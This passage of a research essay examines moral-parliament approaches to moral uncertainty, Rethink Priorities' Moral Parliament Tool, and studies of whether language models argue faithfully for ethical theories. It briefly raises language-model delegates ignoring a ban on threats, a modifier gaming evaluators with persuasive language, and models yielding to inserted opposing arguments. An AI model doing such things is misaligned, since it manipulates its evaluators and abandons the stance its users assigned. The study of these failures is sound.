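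Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also let the bargainers agree on a lottery. For the ventilators, this gives roughly a 91.5 per cent chance of time limits and an 8.5 per cent chance of reallocation. The utilitarians have half the credence and gain the least from time limits, so the formula gives them a small chance of reallocation, which they prefer.

Maximising this product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Each extra unit of gain counts for less than the one before, so the formula favours options that every theory finds reasonably good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt at first found this attractive, since many donors who can't decide between helping poor people and helping animals feel drawn to splitting the money. But if the benefits grow in proportion to the money, the formula rates splitting it no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin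 to choose one cause to receive it all. People who want to split their donations do not generally feel as drawn to the coin toss.

### What happens if bargaining fails

Negotiators usually know what will happen if they fail to agree. Moral theories have no such built-in default, so someone has to stipulate one before the formula can give an answer.

The credence lottery is one natural candidate for the default. Another is the worst score that each theory gives to any available option. With that default, the formula selects time limits with certainty. But adding the fourth policy, which scores −990 under utilitarianism, lowers the worst utilitarian score so much that every other policy becomes a very large gain for utilitarians. The no-removal policy then narrowly has the highest product of the individual policies. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer to leave out dominated options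 when looking for the worst scores.

The default can also reintroduce fanaticism. Suppose a theory with 99 per cent credence scores options X and Y at 10 and 0, and a theory with 1 per cent credence scores them at 0 and 10. If the default scores −10,000 under the likelier theory and −1 under the other, the formula selects Y. The likelier theory's delegates would accept almost anything to avoid the default, so the other theory's delegates can hold out for their favourite. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than averaging, but not immune.

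Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a default based on property. Each theory's delegate controls a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in that theory and, if the delegates reach no deal, spends it as the theory recommends. Someone with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours deworming children and 40 per cent in one that favours soup kitchens would split her donations 60 to 40, unless the delegates had a better deal to make. On the scores Kaczmarek and colleagues use, averaging would send everything to deworming.

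The delegates make a deal when separate spending would be wasteful. Suppose Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which opposes creating any. If each delegate spends half of Jane's money, one funds fertility treatment, the other funds contraception, and their effects cancel out. Both theories give malaria nets a moderate score (3, compared with 10 for each theory's favourite charity), so the delegates agree to spend everything on nets.

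Giving each theory a share of resources in proportion to its credence works best when people can divide the resources. As Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge, it can't settle an all-or-nothing choice such as whether to push someone in front of a trolley. A hospital could in principle run half its ventilators on the utilitarian policy and 30 per cent on the Kantian one, but patients in the same ward would then face different rules for no reason they could accept. The approach also treats a credence like a property right, and it seems that a theory of moral uncertainty ought to justify this rather than assume it.

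### Broken promises and threats

The deal on time limits requires delegates to keep their word. If everyone else votes for time limits, the utilitarians can do better by voting for reallocation, which gives them an even chance of 10 or 7, an average of 8.5. The Kantians are tempted too, because voting for no removal raises their average from 6 to 7.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both groups cheat, they are back at the lottery, which both like less than the deal. Because the parliament actually adopts the option with the most votes, the doctor would then end up with reallocation, just as if she had followed her favourite theory.

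Threats could do more damage. The Kantians score the fourth policy no lower than reallocation, while the utilitarians score it at −990. The 30 Kantian delegates could threaten to vote for it unless the utilitarians support no removal. A 30 per cent chance of that policy would reduce the utilitarians' expected score to about −291, so they would be wise to give in. Delegates are supposed to get more say over the issues they care about most, but here the utilitarians are easier to blackmail because they object so strongly to the policy.

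Defenders can reply that these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate how they behave. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates don't know how the parliament really decides, and they suggest avoiding other strategic voting, such as misrepresenting one's preferences, in the same way. We can also stipulate that promises are binding and that nobody makes threats. Applying Nash's formula directly removes the delegates altogether, so there is nobody to scheme. I think the reply is fair, but it makes the parliament less appealing, since the idea seemed to need only familiar facts about how people negotiate. When language-model agents play the delegates, a ban on threats is also only an instruction, which the agents may not follow.

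### One decision at a time, or many together

A parliament takes account of stakes mainly through trades, so it does badly when there is nothing to trade. In her slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10 per cent sure that it is seriously wrong. Under averaging, this person would probably refrain. With only two options and the credence lottery as the default, Nash's formula gives a 90 per cent probability of eating meat, however serious the possible wrong. Under Newberry and Ord's rule, the person would eat it, because 90 delegates outvote ten.

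Combining decisions gives the delegates something to exchange. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is evenly divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. Utilitarianism makes the donation much more important than the killing, and common-sense morality does the opposite. The scores, with utilitarianism first, are:

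| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reducing extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny applies the formula to each choice separately, she tosses a coin each time, which scores an average of 0 on both theories. If she applies it to the choices together, she lets two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories.

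That is a good argument for combining decisions, but it is hard to know where to stop. A parliament that considered every choice in a person's life at once would avoid the problem, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is a serious defect that the result depends on how one groups decisions, since averaging doesn't have this problem when the theories treat the issues as separate. This and the problem with the coin lead them to tentatively prefer a version of averaging.

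Separate votes can also be inconsistent. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the parliament's choices form a cycle. Newberry and Ord admit that this is a major defect, but they think something like it may be almost unavoidable. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any approach to factual uncertainty must be reckless about tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, be too timid about them, or have circular preferences.

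A theory with no preferences causes a different problem. Suppose the doctor gives 1 per cent credence to the view that all outcomes are equally good. No option is better than the default on that view, so one bracket in the formula is always zero and every option's product is zero. Greaves's slides list this as an open problem. One could exclude such theories because they have nothing to bargain for, but that would be an extra rule that doesn't follow from the idea of a bargain.

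### When credences depend on the option

All these rules assume that a person's credence in a theory is the same whichever option she is considering. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that it should depend on the option. In their example, a robot firefighter is in a hospital in a blockaded country. One room contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains scarce insulin that may save many diabetics if the blockade continues. The robot can predict what happens to the patient but not how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil lower the robot's credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates the insulin room but not when it evaluates the patient's room.

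They show that this can violate the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking does too. In a variation on the case, the robot has credence in act utilitarianism, which evaluates each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules in ordinary situations and calculates consequences in unfamiliar ones. Both rank the insulin room higher:

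| | Insulin room: credence | Insulin room: score | Patient's room: credence | Patient's room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Averaging sends the robot to the patient's room. Two-level utilitarianism scores both rooms highly but has more weight when the patient's room is evaluated, which raises that room's average. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in every subgroup reverses in the total. At Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation isn't necessarily a mistake and that rules that ignore context are incomplete.

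The proof covers a broad class of rules, including averaging, but it is a weaker objection to parliaments, because every delegate would vote for the insulin room however many each theory sends. It is also doubtful that credences should change in this way. The length of the blockade is a question of fact, and the robot's inability to predict it is no evidence that utilitarianism is false. If the robot instead included that uncertainty in the utilitarian score for the insulin room and kept its credences fixed, averaging could never overrule a unanimous ranking. Szabo and Modgil's approach makes more sense if a credence measures how far to trust a theory's evaluation in a given situation, which is closer to how they use the word.

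### Parliaments without moral truth

People who doubt that there is a moral truth, which moral uncertainty seems to require, can still use a parliament. So can people who expect to remain undecided after hearing every argument. Both would assign delegates in proportion to how strongly they feel drawn to each view, and the doctor's calculations would be the same.

The reasons for choosing one rule over another would change, however. Much of the case for averaging comes from gambling, where one outcome will turn out to be real and a person wants to do well on average. If no moral theory is true, there is no such outcome to bet on. The case for bargaining rests more on the value of a fair compromise among a person's commitments, which doesn't require any of them to be true. It would also be harder to say what makes the weights wrong. Someone who believes in moral truth can treat a credence of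 0.3 in Kantian ethics as an estimate that better arguments might correct, while someone who doesn't can only ask whether 0.3 matches what she cares about on reflection.

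## What do existing moral parliament programs do?

Like the doctor in the ventilator example, a program that simulates a moral parliament needs a table of scores before it can average, vote or bargain. In the most developed program, people enter the scores beforehand. A few research projects have instead trained models to produce them or asked language models for them.

In July 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how donors can do the most good, announced a website it had built called the *Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024, *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool*). The delegates are lists of numbers, not language models, and the website applies a formula to them instead of having them argue.

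### Turning a worldview into numbers

The delegates represent *worldviews*, which combine a moral theory with an attitude to risk. Each worldview has weights between 0 and 1 under five headings: which creatures matter, whether future people count as much as living ones, whether creating good things matters as much as preventing bad ones, what makes an outcome valuable, and how much risk is acceptable. The preset Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to animals, gives weight to justice but not pleasure, and is strongly risk-averse. Users can change any of these settings.

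The tool also contains 19 imaginary charitable projects. Each has a profile showing what share of its benefits goes to animals, future people and so on. Each also has a *scale*, which is how much good the project would do if one fully valued everything it achieved.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a later version for health policy. Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, imagine a local government with a grant to fight COVID-19. It can pay for air filters in schools, enforcement of mask rules, antiviral drugs for hospitals, research on a better vaccine, or outreach to get more people vaccinated. One of their six worldviews, the Rule of Rescue, puts people in immediate danger first. It gives present people a weight of 1 and future people a weight of 0. Vaccine research brings 10 per cent of its benefits to present people,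 so only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 of its benefits count. The same sum for all six dimensions gives:

| Dimension | Antivirals: share that counts | Vaccine research: share that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Worse-off or better-off people | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Present or future people | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Incremental or systemic change | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Age of beneficiaries | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Saving or improving lives | 0.91 | 0.55 |
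| Autonomy or general well-being | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.002 |

Clatterbuck and colleagues gave every project the same scale, so scale doesn't affect the comparison. They describe the dimensions as adding up, but their published results match multiplication. They report that averaging across worldviews selects vaccine research, which is the result of multiplying the six shares, while adding them selects vaccine outreach. This matters because multiplying lets one very low share ruin the score of a project that does well on everything else.

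### One grant, eight decision rules

Working through their tables for all six worldviews gives these scores:

| Worldview | Air filters | Mask rules | Antivirals | Vaccine research | Vaccine outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Engineer (future health systems) | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Rule of Rescue | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Capabilities (freedom to flourish) | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
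| Utilitarian | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Libertarian | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Redress of past inequalities | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The user then picks one of eight decision rules. With one seat for each worldview, and assuming that the last pound spent on a project does as much good as the first, the rules give very different advice:

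| Rule | How it works | Where the grant goes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Picks the highest average score | All to vaccine research |
| Borda voting | Gives projects points for each worldview's ranking | All to vaccine outreach |
| Ranked-choice voting | Eliminates the weakest project and transfers its votes | All to vaccine outreach |
| Approval voting | Delegates approve any allocation above a threshold | Vaccine research and outreach |
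| Moral marketplace | Each worldview spends its share of the budget | A third each to research and outreach, a sixth each to antivirals and air filters |
| Nash bargaining | Starts from the marketplace and looks for deals | A similar spread |
| Maximin | Raises the score of the least satisfied worldview | Almost even |
| My favourite theory | Follows the worldview with most seats | No answer, since all six are tied |

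Outreach wins the ranked votes because no worldview ranks it below third. Research wins on averages because two worldviews strongly favour it. Only half the delegates approved of the option that won the approval vote.

The averaging result also depends on how the scores are scaled. The utilitarian's scores average 0.48 and the redress worldview's average 0.07, although each has one seat. The utilitarian gives full weight to nearly everything, so its scores are multiplied by few fractions, while a worldview with more particular concerns gets lower scores and has less influence on the average. If we rescale the worldviews' scores, as in the ventilator example, outreach beats research by 0.59 to 0.44. Using a common range of 0 to 1 for the weights therefore doesn't solve the problem of comparing theories.

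When Clatterbuck and colleagues added Social Engineers and utilitarians to the parliament, nearly every rule favoured vaccine research, but allocations under the bargaining rules changed less because the minority worldviews still controlled part of the budget. The money is spread more widely if the model assumes diminishing returns, meaning each extra pound does less good. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* makes this assumption. In its results, averaging gives vaccine projects only a slight majority of the funds, and maximin leans towards antivirals.

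### What visible numbers reveal

Because the numbers are public, a reader can find the ones that produce a result. In a second case study, on global health, malaria treatment for adults narrowly beats malaria prevention for children when the parliament votes. Clatterbuck and colleagues attribute this to adults' lower survival rates and greater loss of autonomy. But their utilitarian gives autonomy no weight and still scores adult treatment at 0.68 and child prevention at 0.48.

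The reason is the age weights, which are 1 for adults and 0.42 for children, with no explanation in the appendix. Few utilitarians would accept them, since a child who survives usually has more years to live. If the weight for children were 1, the utilitarian's scores would be 0.73 for adult treatment and 1.00 for child prevention. Because the weights are explicit, readers who disagree with this correction can see what it changes.

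A harder problem is that some moral views may not fit the format. A project loses points for violating someone's rights, but enough benefits elsewhere can outweigh the loss, which someone who believes in absolute prohibitions would reject. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge this and think other ways of modelling duties could help. Rethink Priorities also doubts that deontologists would behave like consequentialists in a parliament, because deontologists care more about whether an act is permissible than how much value it produces.

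### What would a community of donors fund?

The original tool's main case study is about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In a 2019 survey, about 67 per cent of its members identified most with utilitarianism, 12 per cent with another form of consequentialism, 8 per cent with virtue ethics and 3.5 per cent with deontology. Rethink Priorities used these figures as a rough guide, giving two-thirds of the seats to different kinds of utilitarians. The parliament chose among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophe prevention.

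The money went to preventing catastrophes under "my favourite theory", to shrimp welfare and AI safety under expected choiceworthiness, and to shrimp welfare alone under ranked-choice voting. Approval voting, the marketplace and Nash bargaining spread it across all three causes. The survey can't show which of these is right. It asked people which view they identified with most, not how confident they were, so the seats reflect how many people in the movement favour each view rather than anyone's moral uncertainty.

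The results depend on factual estimates as well as values. The Cassandra Fund, one of the projects, tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival so that governments pass safety laws. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project, yet it does poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting when all worldviews have equal seats. Multiplying its scale by ten makes it a favourite under the first two rules but not under approval voting. The scale has no effect on a worldview that counts only people alive today.

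Nobody knows the right scale to within a factor of ten, since it depends on how long and how good the future would be. Rethink Priorities chose defaults that made the worldviews rank projects in intuitive ways. That is reasonable for a teaching tool, but a sensible-looking ranking is therefore no evidence that the model works. Rethink Priorities staff spent many hours on the settings and found it hard to agree. A donor would probably find it harder still, and according to the tool's fundraising page on Manifund, some users may not know how to set their credences.

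### Earlier programs that trained models

Two older research projects used machine learning. In one, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained software to act in small grid-world versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit people unless someone intervenes. People still wrote the scores for each theory, but the software learned how to cast each theory's votes over a series of actions.

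In one version, the software can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. With five people in that group, the scores are:

| | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Ecoffet and Lehman first tried *Nash voting*, which gave each theory a budget of votes to divide freely among the actions. Each theory put all its votes on its favourite, so the theory with slightly more credence always won and the software never diverted the trolley. They then tried *variance voting*, which divides each theory's scores by their typical spread and sets its votes in proportion to the results. The spreads in the table are equal, so at equal credence diverting wins with an average of −1.5, against −2.5 for the other two options. But adding a "doomsday"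 action that neither theory would choose weakened the utilitarian vote and often changed the decision, much as the fourth ventilator policy did.

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three copies of a small language model on examples labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, then combined their scores with equal weights. The combination matched common-sense moral judgments 82.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 to 77.1 per cent for the individual models. Combining imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy, so the gain doesn't show that the method handles moral uncertainty well. The labels also fit the theories only loosely. For utilitarianism, for example, crowdworkers judged only the well-being of the person in the sentence, not of everyone affected.

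Takeshita and colleagues also asked three philosophy doctoral students whether the system would help someone think through a moral question. All three said it wouldn't help experts, and two said it wouldn't help anyone else either, because it gave no reasons.

### Delegates that write

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes using language models as delegates. Its Automated Moral Parliament has one delegate each for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and each delegate consists of three models. A *generator* writes an answer from the theory's point of view. A *modifier* edits the other delegates' answers to make them more acceptable to its own theory. An *evaluator* gives each final answer a score from 0 to 1.

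In one example, 20 people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares, the utilitarian proposes larger shares for people who contribute more, and the virtue ethicist proposes giving food to those in need. The other two then edit the virtue ethicist's answer into a plan that none of the three had proposed. It gives everyone a portion, puts those in need first and uses what is left to reward work.

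Ouwerx and colleagues planned to train each modifier with rewards for satisfying its own theory, satisfying all the theories together and producing the highest-scoring answer. A modifier would get the last reward only if its own theory's score passed a threshold, so that it didn't just learn to please everyone. The researchers still worried that a deontologist modifier might use the language of compassion to recommend a killing and win the other evaluators' approval.

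The mechanism Ouwerx and colleagues propose involves no debate or voting, although they write of delegates who do both. It selects the answer with the highest credence-weighted total of the evaluators' scores. This is expected choiceworthiness under another name, which is odd because they list that rule as a rival to test against and call it difficult to automate. The new part is the editing before the scoring.

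They tested only the evaluators, using 2023 versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT, and never ran the editing. Each model saw 40 question-and-answer pairs with human scores for the three theories, then scored 20 new pairs. For comparison, the same models gave each answer a single moral score without seeing any examples. The evaluators' total squared error was lower by 35.2 per cent for Claude, 72.3 per cent for Bard and 64.3 per cent for ChatGPT.

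The comparison was bound to favour the evaluators, because no single number can match human scores that differ between moral theories. For example, the statement that lying is acceptable if it prevents greater harm has human scores of 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics. The evaluators also had 40 examples to learn from, so it's unclear how much of their advantage came from the examples and how much from scoring each theory separately. Their errors were still large, typically about 0.22 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

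### Scores or conversation

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of a complete parliament in which language-model delegates hold seats according to credence, bargain and vote. Szabo and Modgil suggest structured dialogue and argumentation as an alternative to combining bare scores, but only as future work. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), formal arguments for and against a plan can attack one another, but the theories are ranked, and higher-ranked theories take priority. *MET* (2026) has one language model choose among ways to handle moral uncertainty, such as following the most probable theory or maximising expected value. The user then loses control of that choice, which made a large difference to the COVID-19 grant.

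Every step of Rethink Priorities' approach can be inspected, but its delegates can only divide money among the projects on the list, which is a serious limit when the best answer is a compromise nobody has thought of. In the ventilator example, time limits were acceptable under all three theories, but someone had to list them as an option first. Delegates that can write could propose such a policy themselves.

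A drawback is that the base model then decides what each theory would accept and how highly that theory would rate the result. A Kantian agent might agree to time limits because Kantian ethics allows them or because the model tends to agree with whoever spoke last. Evaluators with errors of 0.22 or more also couldn't reliably choose between options as close as vaccine research and outreach, whose averages differ by 0.02.

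The two approaches could be combined by having language models draft and amend the options and people then score them with published weights. A first test could give the models the ventilator case, leave time limits off the list of options, and measure how often the models propose them. Philosophers who defend each theory could then score the resulting options without knowing which came from a model.

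## Can a language model argue faithfully for an ethical theory?

Giving a Kantian agent 30 per cent of the seats in a moral parliament achieves little if the agent doesn't argue as a Kantian would. Fidelity to an ethical theory has three parts, and an agent can manage some of them while failing at others:

- *Concepts.* The agent uses the theory's ideas correctly. A Kantian agent that opposes a lie because people may find out and stop trusting doctors has given a consequentialist's reason.
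- *Verdicts.* The agent reaches the conclusions that the theory supports, given the facts of the case.
- *Steadiness.* The agent keeps to the theory when someone rewords the question or argues against it. It can still change its verdict if it learns a fact that matters to the theory.

### Two Kantians and a lie

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, describe a woman with late-stage dementia who is in the last days of her life. She wakes terrified every morning and asks where her husband is, because she has forgotten he died five years ago. Her child tells her he is at the grocery store.

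A textbook Kantian would say that everyone has a duty not to lie, so a child who lies to their mother acts wrongly, however much the lie comforts her.

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines Kantian ethics to include respect for other people's choices and a duty to promote their happiness. Before judging the lie, a careful Kantian would notice that the child is lying for the mother's own sake and isn't using her for some other purpose. The Kantian would ask whether the lie takes away a choice the mother could still make. The Kantian would also ask whether the child has to choose between lying and breaking the news, since the child could instead ask the mother to talk about her husband. Some careful Kantians would still conclude that the lie is wrong.

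The two Kantians may therefore reach the same verdict by entirely different reasoning. A panel that only counts votes would not distinguish between them, but a hospital writing guidance for dementia nurses would learn more from the careful one, whose argument includes a suggestion for what the nurses could say.

### Scoring arguments against a rubric

MoReBench-Theory, the part of Chiu and colleagues' benchmark that covers ethical theories, is the most direct test of whether models use a theory's concepts correctly. It has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories: Kantian ethics, act utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, and two social contract theories. These two are Thomas Scanlon's contractualism and David Gauthier's contractarianism, which is based on the rules self-interested people would agree to if they bargained.

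The team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds with a doctorate, to write rubrics for the whole benchmark. A rubric lists at least 20 yes-or-no criteria for one scenario, each with a weight from −3 to +3. In a climbing scenario from the benchmark's general set, for example, the criteria include considering that the strongest climber's altitude sickness may signal danger for the others (+3) and recommending that the others leave the sick climber behind (−3). For the theory set, the experts reasoned only from the theory in question.

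Each model received a scenario and a one-paragraph definition of the theory, and had to apply the theory to reason about the scenario and reach a decision. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, judged whether the response met each weighted criterion. The score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of the total weight that a response earns by including what it should and avoiding what it shouldn't.

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored both the final answers and the *thinking traces*, which are the reasoning that a model produces before it answers:

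| Theory | Thinking trace: average | Thinking trace: lowest and highest model | Final answer: average | Final answer: lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian ethics | 65.9 | 44.6 to 75.4 | 77.4 | 70.4 to 81.3 |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 33.3 to 79.0 | 76.0 | 66.4 to 81.8 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6 | 41.3 to 72.0 | 73.1 | 62.9 to 79.4 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 27.9 to 74.7 | 73.5 | 63.6 to 78.5 |
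| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 | 27.3 to 72.2 | 68.8 | 55.0 to 78.3 |

The paper's main results come from the thinking traces, but the other agents on a panel normally read only final answers, so the last two columns matter more here. Scores in those columns also vary much less between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 35.0 on its traces and 73.4 on its answers. For closed models such as Gemini, the available trace is usually a summary, and the Gemini summaries in the paper mostly describe what the model is about to consider. The very low trace scores therefore probably reflect missing text more than poor understanding.

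Contractarianism comes last on both measures. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models do best on Kantian ethics and utilitarianism because academics write more about these theories, or because of how companies train models on human preferences, but they test neither explanation. Models may also soften contractarianism, which is built on self-interest, towards the views they usually express. Or the contractarian rubrics may be harder to satisfy, since each theory has its own scenarios and criteria.

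### Reading the scores

A high score means that an answer makes most of the points a philosopher wanted to see. That is good evidence that the model can use the theory's concepts, although the definition in the prompt supplied some of them. A persona file also supplies a definition, so the test is close to what an agent does on a panel.

The judge model seems about as reliable as a second philosopher. On 100 cases from the general set, it agreed with an expert's labels with a macro-F1 score of 77.2 out of 100, and a second expert scored 74.9. The researchers report no such check for the theory set, where judging may be harder because a criterion can depend on whether an answer used a technical idea correctly.

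Chiu and colleagues asked two groups of experts to argue 30 of the general cases at the level of a trained philosopher, and the experts' arguments averaged only 53 and 55, so a score of 77 should not be read as 23 points short of a good philosopher. The experts wrote about 500 words each, less than most of the models, and a longer answer can meet more criteria. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the shortest answers, got the two lowest overall scores for final answers on the theory set.

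The wording of the criteria also affects the scores. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria from the general set against the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should fit most good answers, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 and a reviewing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrote 44 per cent of them, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality better than the original scores suggested.

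This is partly convincing, because the philosophers had often combined several demands in one criterion. But language models rewrote the test, and the new version barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2.

In the same study, Zhu and Lazar asked models to write a rubric for a case instead of arguing about it. GPT-5.4's rubric covered 88.0 per cent of the philosophers' criteria, by weight, compared with 68.2 per cent for its ordinary answer. An agent on a panel may therefore leave out less if it lists everything its theory makes relevant before it argues. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, reached 85.7 per cent on the same test, so the judge may have been lenient.

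As of October 2026, there appear to be no published MoReBench-Theory scores for models released in 2026. On the general set with the original criteria, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 70.2 and 73.0, slightly below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.1. A newer model is therefore not necessarily a better advocate, at least as measured by a rubric.

Rubrics are weakest at checking whether the verdict follows from the reasons, which Zhu and Lazar say the method cannot do. An agent could list every Kantian consideration about lying to a dying mother, then approve the lie because she will feel happier. It might lose only a few points despite abandoning its theory in the last sentence.

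### Rewording the question

Nokhiz and colleagues tried to measure steadiness directly, using the dementia case and three others. In one, a library manager divides money between busy branches and small ones. In another, a hospital director funds palliative care for ten dying children instead of a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year. In the third, a manager must decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee.

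For each case, they wrote three questions in the language of deontology, three in the language of utilitarianism and three in the language of virtue ethics. They put all 36 questions to three fairly small open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Gemini and human annotators then turned the answers into modal logic, a formal notation for claims about what must, may or ought to be the case. Finally, the researchers compared the answers to each set of three questions in pairs and counted the pairs that conflicted. With three models and three pairs each, every cell below is out of nine:

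| Case | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to the mother | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Library budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Children's care or screening | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissing the employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total out of 36 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The paper's headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78 per cent, comes from the top left cell, where the rate was seven out of nine. Across the experiment, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 per cent. The paper's averages for utilitarianism and virtue ethics are higher than its results by case imply.

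The experiment is weaker evidence about fidelity than it looks, because the questions never name a theory and often lead toward opposite conclusions. One question about the mother states that the child is violating a universal duty to tell the truth. Another states that telling her the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both then ask whether this is morally correct, so the models were answering leading questions about two different acts.

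Some questions also change the facts. In one library question, small branches would benefit far more from the money, and in another, an even split would reduce total library use. A faithful utilitarian should judge these differently, yet Nokhiz and colleagues count Llama's change of answer as a conflict. Other conflicts are slight. In one answer about the mother, Llama wrote that the right choice depends on motives and consequences. In another, it wrote that the choice depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. Most readers would find these compatible.

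Llama's answers do show a problem with the theories' concepts. Both questions used the vocabulary of duty, and both times Llama made the answer depend partly on consequences, which few Kantians would do. When a question about libraries used the vocabulary of utility, Llama defended the small branches by appealing to equality and social justice. Phrasing a question in a theory's vocabulary evidently doesn't make a small model reason from that theory. A persona should name the theory and define it.

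A better test of steadiness would give the agent a named theory, keep the facts fixed and vary only the wording. It would then change one fact that ought to reverse the verdict, so that researchers could count verdicts that wrongly stayed the same as well as those that wrongly changed. Such tests are uncommon. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. Only 13 tested whether instructions could steer a model towards a different moral outlook, and 28 tested consistency.

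### Giving way to an opponent

An agent on a panel has to keep to its theory while others argue against it, but models that haven't been assigned a theory mix several. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason through 1,200 moral questions in four steps. Another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five theories. The theory with the most points changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 per cent of the time. This somewhat overstates the instability, because the leading theory most often had only about 35 points, so a small shift in emphasis could replace it.

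Language models were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion when their reasoning switched between ethical theories as when it was steadier. Hard questions might cause both the switching and the persuasion, so this doesn't show that holding an agent to one theory would make it harder to persuade.

In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues told models to use a single theory throughout. With step-by-step prompts, accuracy against the benchmarks' labels fell from 60.8 to 53.4 per cent. The researchers call the restriction counterproductive, which makes sense if the aim is to match the labels. On a moral panel, lower accuracy could be a good sign, because to the extent that the labels record ordinary moral judgments, a faithful utilitarian or contractarian should sometimes disagree with them.

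Chiu and colleagues found that a model's choice depends heavily on the reasoning just before it. In 30 dilemmas from the general set, they replaced models' thinking traces with a philosopher's argument for the opposite choice. The three models they tested changed their choice 81 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent or less when the inserted argument supported their original choice. An agent that rehearses its opponents' case at length before it speaks might therefore abandon its own theory. The effect is probably weaker in a debate, where the opposing argument comes from another speaker.

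Philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) complained that models change their positions too easily and that those positions have no "weight". When they pointed out a problem, the model often produced a correction that sounded convincing but didn't address it. Those models are now old and had no persona to defend. A designer can also make agents more stubborn, as Jang and colleagues did with a one-line reminder of each agent's starting position.

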